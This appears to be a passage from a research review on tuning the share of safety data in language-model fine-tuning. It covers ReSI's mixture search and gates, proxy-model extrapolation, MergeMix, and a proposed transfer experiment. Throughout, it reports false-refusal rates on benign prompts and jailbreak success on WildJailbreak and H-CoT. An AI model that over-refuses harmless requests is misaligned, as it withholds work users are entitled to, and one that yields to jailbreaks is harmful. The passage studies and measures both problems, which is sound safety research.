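| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.1% → 0.5% | 80.5% → 17.0% | 4.0% → 1.2% | 94.5% → 93.2% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 85.2% → 2.6% | 100% → 27.7% | 4.0% → 6.8% | 86.5% → 84.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.2% → 0.7% | 98.7% → 37.7% | 3.6% → 1.6% | 95.8% → 93.7% |
| Safin-1 (35B) | 2.1% → 0.4% | 64.8% → 43.4% | 11.6% → 14.4% | 90.1% → 88.3% |

Violations fell sharply on all four models, and false refusals fell on two. On Ministral, two existing methods did worse on both measures, with WildJailbreak violations of 20% and 9% and false refusals of 10% and 16%. However, Ministral lost 5 points on a test of graduate-level science questions and 3 points on a broad knowledge test. The gate checks neither ability, so it could not reject the model for these losses.

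The result was less favourable in *Safin-1.5*. The researchers first modified Safin-1 so that they could remove hazardous biological and cyber knowledge from it, then applied ReSI. False refusals on XSTest rose from 4.8% to 13.2%, while the rates for four leading models from other companies were between 0% and 1.2%. The 8.4-point increase is far more than the three points that the original ReSI gate allows. The validation set may have been too small to detect the increase, or the researchers may have used a looser limit or a different reference model.

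### The mixtures that ReSI selected

The four models ended up with very different data in the first round of supervised training.

| Model | Training method | Harmful prompts | Benign prompts | General data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Critiques of the model's own answers | 78% | 22% | – |
| Ministral-3-14B | Critiques of the model's own answers | 67% | 33% | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Responses to harmful and benign prompts | 65% | 15% | 20% |
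| Safin-1 (35B) | Responses to harmful and benign prompts | 47% | 38% | 15% |

The larger Qwen model received a higher share of harmful prompts than Ministral, the opposite of what the Llama experiments would suggest. But the two models differed in more than size. Before training, Qwen complied with 4% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and Ministral with 54%, and Qwen's learning rate was twenty times Ministral's. Their shares of harmful prompts also aren't safety shares in the usual sense, because the prompts came with critiques and a verdict of safe or unsafe, which taught the models to judge answers as well as to avoid giving harmful ones.

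The mixture for a single model could change just as much between training rounds. DeepSeek's share of harmful prompts was 65% in the first two rounds and 28% in the third, when benign prompts made up more than half of the data. A model that already refuses most attacks may need more training on harmless requests than on harmful ones, so the first round's share may not suit later rounds.

### A failure that the pilots did not prevent

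In the second round of the search on Qwen, Zheng and colleagues compared three pilots that used the same training method with different attack sources. All three nearly eliminated violations on WildJailbreak, so the system ranked them on H-CoT, a harder set of 50 attacks. Eight of those attacks still succeeded with the best source, compared with 15 for each of the other two.

The full run increased the data from 1,022 to 4,092 examples, half of them benign. Successful H-CoT attacks rose from 8 to 13, and the model failed the instruction-following gate, with 46 of 50 prompts correct against 49 for the original model. Reinforcement learning then raised instruction following to 48 of 50 and cut successful H-CoT attacks to 2 in the selected version. A version from later in the same run had 4 successful attacks, so the stopping point also mattered.

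The pilots had already shown signs of the problem, following the instructions in only 45 or 46 of the 50 prompts. The system did not use these scores because it screened pilots only for safety. Checking the pilots for false refusals and general ability would have taken little effort and could have prompted an earlier change to the recipe.

The case also shows that a small experiment can be unreliable even when it uses the same model as the full run. The pilot and the full run differed in the amount of data, the mixture and the number of updates. Zheng and colleagues note that the comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of scale, and a difference of 5 attacks out of 50 could be chance.

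The gate is unreliable because its validation sets are small. By default, ReSI checks 50 harmless requests and 50 instruction-following prompts. Each harmless request is worth two percentage points, so the three-point limit allows one extra refusal but not two. Suppose the original model answers all 50. A new model that wrongly refuses 6% of all such requests, twice the permitted loss, would have about a 19% chance of passing. One that refuses 2%, which is within the limit, would have about a 26% chance of failing.

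The final scores on XSTest, instruction following and H-CoT may be too favourable, because the prompts that guided the search also appear in the final tests. The falls in violations on WildJailbreak and X-Teaming are the most trustworthy, because the WildJailbreak test set was separate and X-Teaming played no part in selection. Each result comes from a single training run, and a rise of 2.8 points in false refusals, as on Ministral and Safin-1, is only 7 of the 250 XSTest prompts.

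### Extending the trend from several small models

It takes less compute to repeat the search on smaller models of several sizes and extend the trend in the best share than to search on the large model. Suppose the best safety share is 16% at 1 billion parameters and 8% at 10 billion. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in size, the best share at 100 billion is 4%.

Small errors grow in this calculation. If noise makes the best share at 10 billion look like 10%, the prediction for 100 billion becomes 6.25%. If it looks like 6%, the prediction becomes 2.25%. An error of two points either way on the proxy therefore makes the highest prediction nearly three times the lowest. A third proxy size would help show whether the trend is real.

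Scale-aware laws do this for loss with a fitted formula. Li, Gu and Zhang used their capacity-aware law to find a good mixture with less compute than one full training run of the target model. The law's derivation assumes that the proportions of different kinds of content vary only mildly between mixtures. A search over safety shares from 1% to 16% breaks that assumption if refusals count as a separate kind. Dai and Zheng's method needs proxy models of only one size, but they had to exclude mixtures that gave any domain zero weight, because their formula predicts infinite loss there. A model fine-tuned without safety data still refuses some harmful requests, so the formula would need changing before it could describe violations.

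Neither study measured refusals, and Dai and Zheng leave downstream tasks to future work. Li, Gu and Zhang do include a step that a developer could adapt. They predict benchmark accuracy from a model's losses on more than 200 validation sets with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = C + A / (1 + exp(k · L + B))

L is the list of losses, k gives each loss a weight, and A, B and C are constants. Every saved version of a model provides another data point, so fitting the curve takes little compute. A similar curve could predict a refusal rate from a continuous refusal score. This would help only if the relationship were the same in small and large models, which no published study seems to have checked.

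### Using proxies to make a shortlist

A developer can also use small proxy models to discard poor mixtures, then test the rest on the large model and choose among them by counting its refusals. This assumes only that the large model's best mixture, or one nearly as good, is among those kept. The small and large models don't have to rank all the mixtures in the same order.

The two-distribution illustration shows how much this can help. The table gives the sum of the violation and false refusal rates, in percentage points, for six safety shares.

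| Safety share | Small model (d = 1) | Large model (d = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82 | 15 |
| 5% | 76 | **13** |
| 10% | 66 | 18 |
| 15% | **62** | 31 |
| 20% | 66 | 50 |
| 30% | 86 | 84 |

Copying the small model's best share, 15%, would make the large model's score 18 points worse than at its own best share, 5%. If the developer instead tested the small model's top three shares on the large model, 10% would score best and the gap would shrink to 5 points. The shortlist would miss 5% because it ranked fourth on the small model, but adding the next lower share would include it. Since larger models often seem to need less safety data, a shortlist should include some shares below the small model's best.

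Screening mixtures on a small proxy first can save a substantial amount of money. At Olmo 3's price of about $18,000 per supervised fine-tuning run, testing twenty mixtures on the target would cost $360,000. Testing all twenty on a proxy with a tenth of the parameters and the same data, then four on the target, would cost about $108,000. Developers must measure both refusal rates and general ability on the proxies, or the shortlisted recipes may fail for the reason Qwen's did.

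Chen and colleagues' survey of data mixing describes two methods, ADMIRE and MFMS-GP, that combine small and large runs more flexibly. Both use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of an untried mixture from the results for similar mixtures and model sizes. MFMS-GP also takes the number of training steps into account. A Gaussian process also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which helps a developer decide which mixture to try next and at what size. Both methods come from work on pre-training and assume that performance changes gradually with size. No published study seems to have tested them, or any shortlist from smaller proxies, on refusals. ReSI is the closest to such a test, but its pilots are short runs of the target model rather than of a smaller one.

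### Replacing training runs with merged models

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MergeMix*, avoid most of the training runs by averaging models. They start with one pre-trained model and train a separate copy, called an expert, on each domain. They then add a weighted average of the experts' parameter changes to the original model:

merged model = original + Σ αₖ (expert k − original)

The weights αₖ sum to one, and each merged model stands in for a model trained on a mixture with the same weights. The researchers tested 40 merged models on benchmarks, fitted a regression to the scores, and used the weights with the best predicted scores as the data mixture for a real training run.

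The method works best when training changes the parameters only a little. Let gₖ be the gradient of the loss on domain k at the start, Hₖ the curvature of that loss, η the learning rate and T the number of steps. Training on a mixture with weights λₖ changes the parameters by approximately

−ηT Σ λₖgₖ + ½(ηT)² Σₖ Σⱼ λₖλⱼHₖgⱼ

Merging experts with the same weights gives

−ηT Σ λₖgₖ + ½(ηT)² Σ λₖHₖgₖ

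The first terms are identical, and the second terms differ mainly because merging leaves out the products Hₖgⱼ for different domains, which describe how learning one domain changes what the model learns from another. To keep the second terms small, Wang and colleagues trained each expert on only 5 billion tokens, compared with 200 billion for a full run.

They used an 8-billion-parameter model and four domains: mathematics, code, fine-tuning data, and web and other text. To check the method, they trained the model in full on 12 mixtures. The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.92 overall, and ranged from 0.72 for language tasks to 0.98 for knowledge tasks. The final mixture averaged 58.4 on the benchmarks, slightly above the 57.9 for a mixture the company's data team had found by hand over ten full runs. Training the four experts took a hundredth as much computation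 as those ten runs, not counting the benchmark tests.

The researchers then used the same data mixture for a 16-billion-parameter model, where it again beat the hand-tuned mixture. This is a modest test of transfer because both are mixture-of-experts models that use 1.4 billion parameters for each token, and because a comparison with one other mixture does not show which mixture would have been best at 16 billion parameters.

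The benchmarks covered knowledge, language, reasoning, mathematics and code, but not refusals. In principle, MergeMix suits refusals well, because a developer could give each merged model harmful and borderline prompts and count how many it answers. But the method assumes that domains interfere little with one another. That held for the four domains in the study, whose experts changed the parameters in largely unrelated directions. It may not hold for refusals, because *Discern Truth from Falsehood* found that harmful and borderline prompts have similar gradients, yet the model has to learn to refuse the first and answer the second. An expert trained only on refusals might also learn to refuse everything, which would move its parameters too far from the original model's for averaging to be reliable.

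### A test of whether the safety share transfers

Fine-tuning models of three sizes on the same range of shares of safety data could settle much of this. The table gives one possible design for the experiment.

| Setting | Choice |
|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, before any assistant training |
| Data budget | 100,000 examples in every run, with the same number of passes |
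| Safety shares | 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 16% |
| Borderline prompts | 2% in every run, with general data making up the rest |
| Seeds | Three for each combination of size and share |
| Test prompts | 2,000 harmful and 2,000 borderline, from sources not used in training |
| Responses | Three per prompt, assessed by the same judge at every size |

Because the budget is fixed, each share contains the same number of safety examples at every model size, from 1,000 at 1% to 16,000 at 16%, so the amount of data can't explain a difference between sizes. The researchers should use the same wording style for all the safe responses and should not repeat examples to reach the higher shares. They should choose a learning rate for each size at the 4% share, since a poor learning rate can change which data looks best. If the best share at any size is 1% or 16%, they should extend the range of shares.

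This makes 45 runs, plus about nine to set the learning rates. Together they would take about as much computation as 23 runs of the largest model. At Olmo 3's cost per example, training would come to less than $20,000. The second model family could be Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, because model size has affected false refusals differently in Llama and Qwen models.

The same runs could test the corrections that take less compute. Before training the 32-billion-parameter model, the researchers would use the two smaller ones to predict its best share. Each model is between four and five times the size of the one before, so if the best share were 8% at 1.5 billion and 4% at 7 billion, they would predict 2% at 32 billion. The results would also show how long a shortlist from the smallest model must be to include the largest model's best share. For a first test of MergeMix on refusals,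 it would be enough to train three 7-billion-parameter experts, one on harmful requests, one on borderline prompts and one on general data.

The researchers must decide in advance how to weigh the two error rates and how much loss of general ability to accept. They could use the plain sum of the rates as the main score and count violations four times as heavily in a second analysis. Picking the lowest of five noisy scores makes the chosen share look better than it is. So once they know the best share at each size, they should retrain the largest model with three new seeds on its own best share and on the smallest model's.

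Copying the small model's share would count as a failure if, in these new runs, the large model scored at least 5 points worse with that share than with its own best share. For example, it might refuse 5 more of every 100 borderline prompts with no fall in violations. A smaller gap could easily come from differences between training runs, so the researchers would need more seeds to tell whether it was real. A correction would fail if the large model scored no better with the corrected share than with the uncorrected one.
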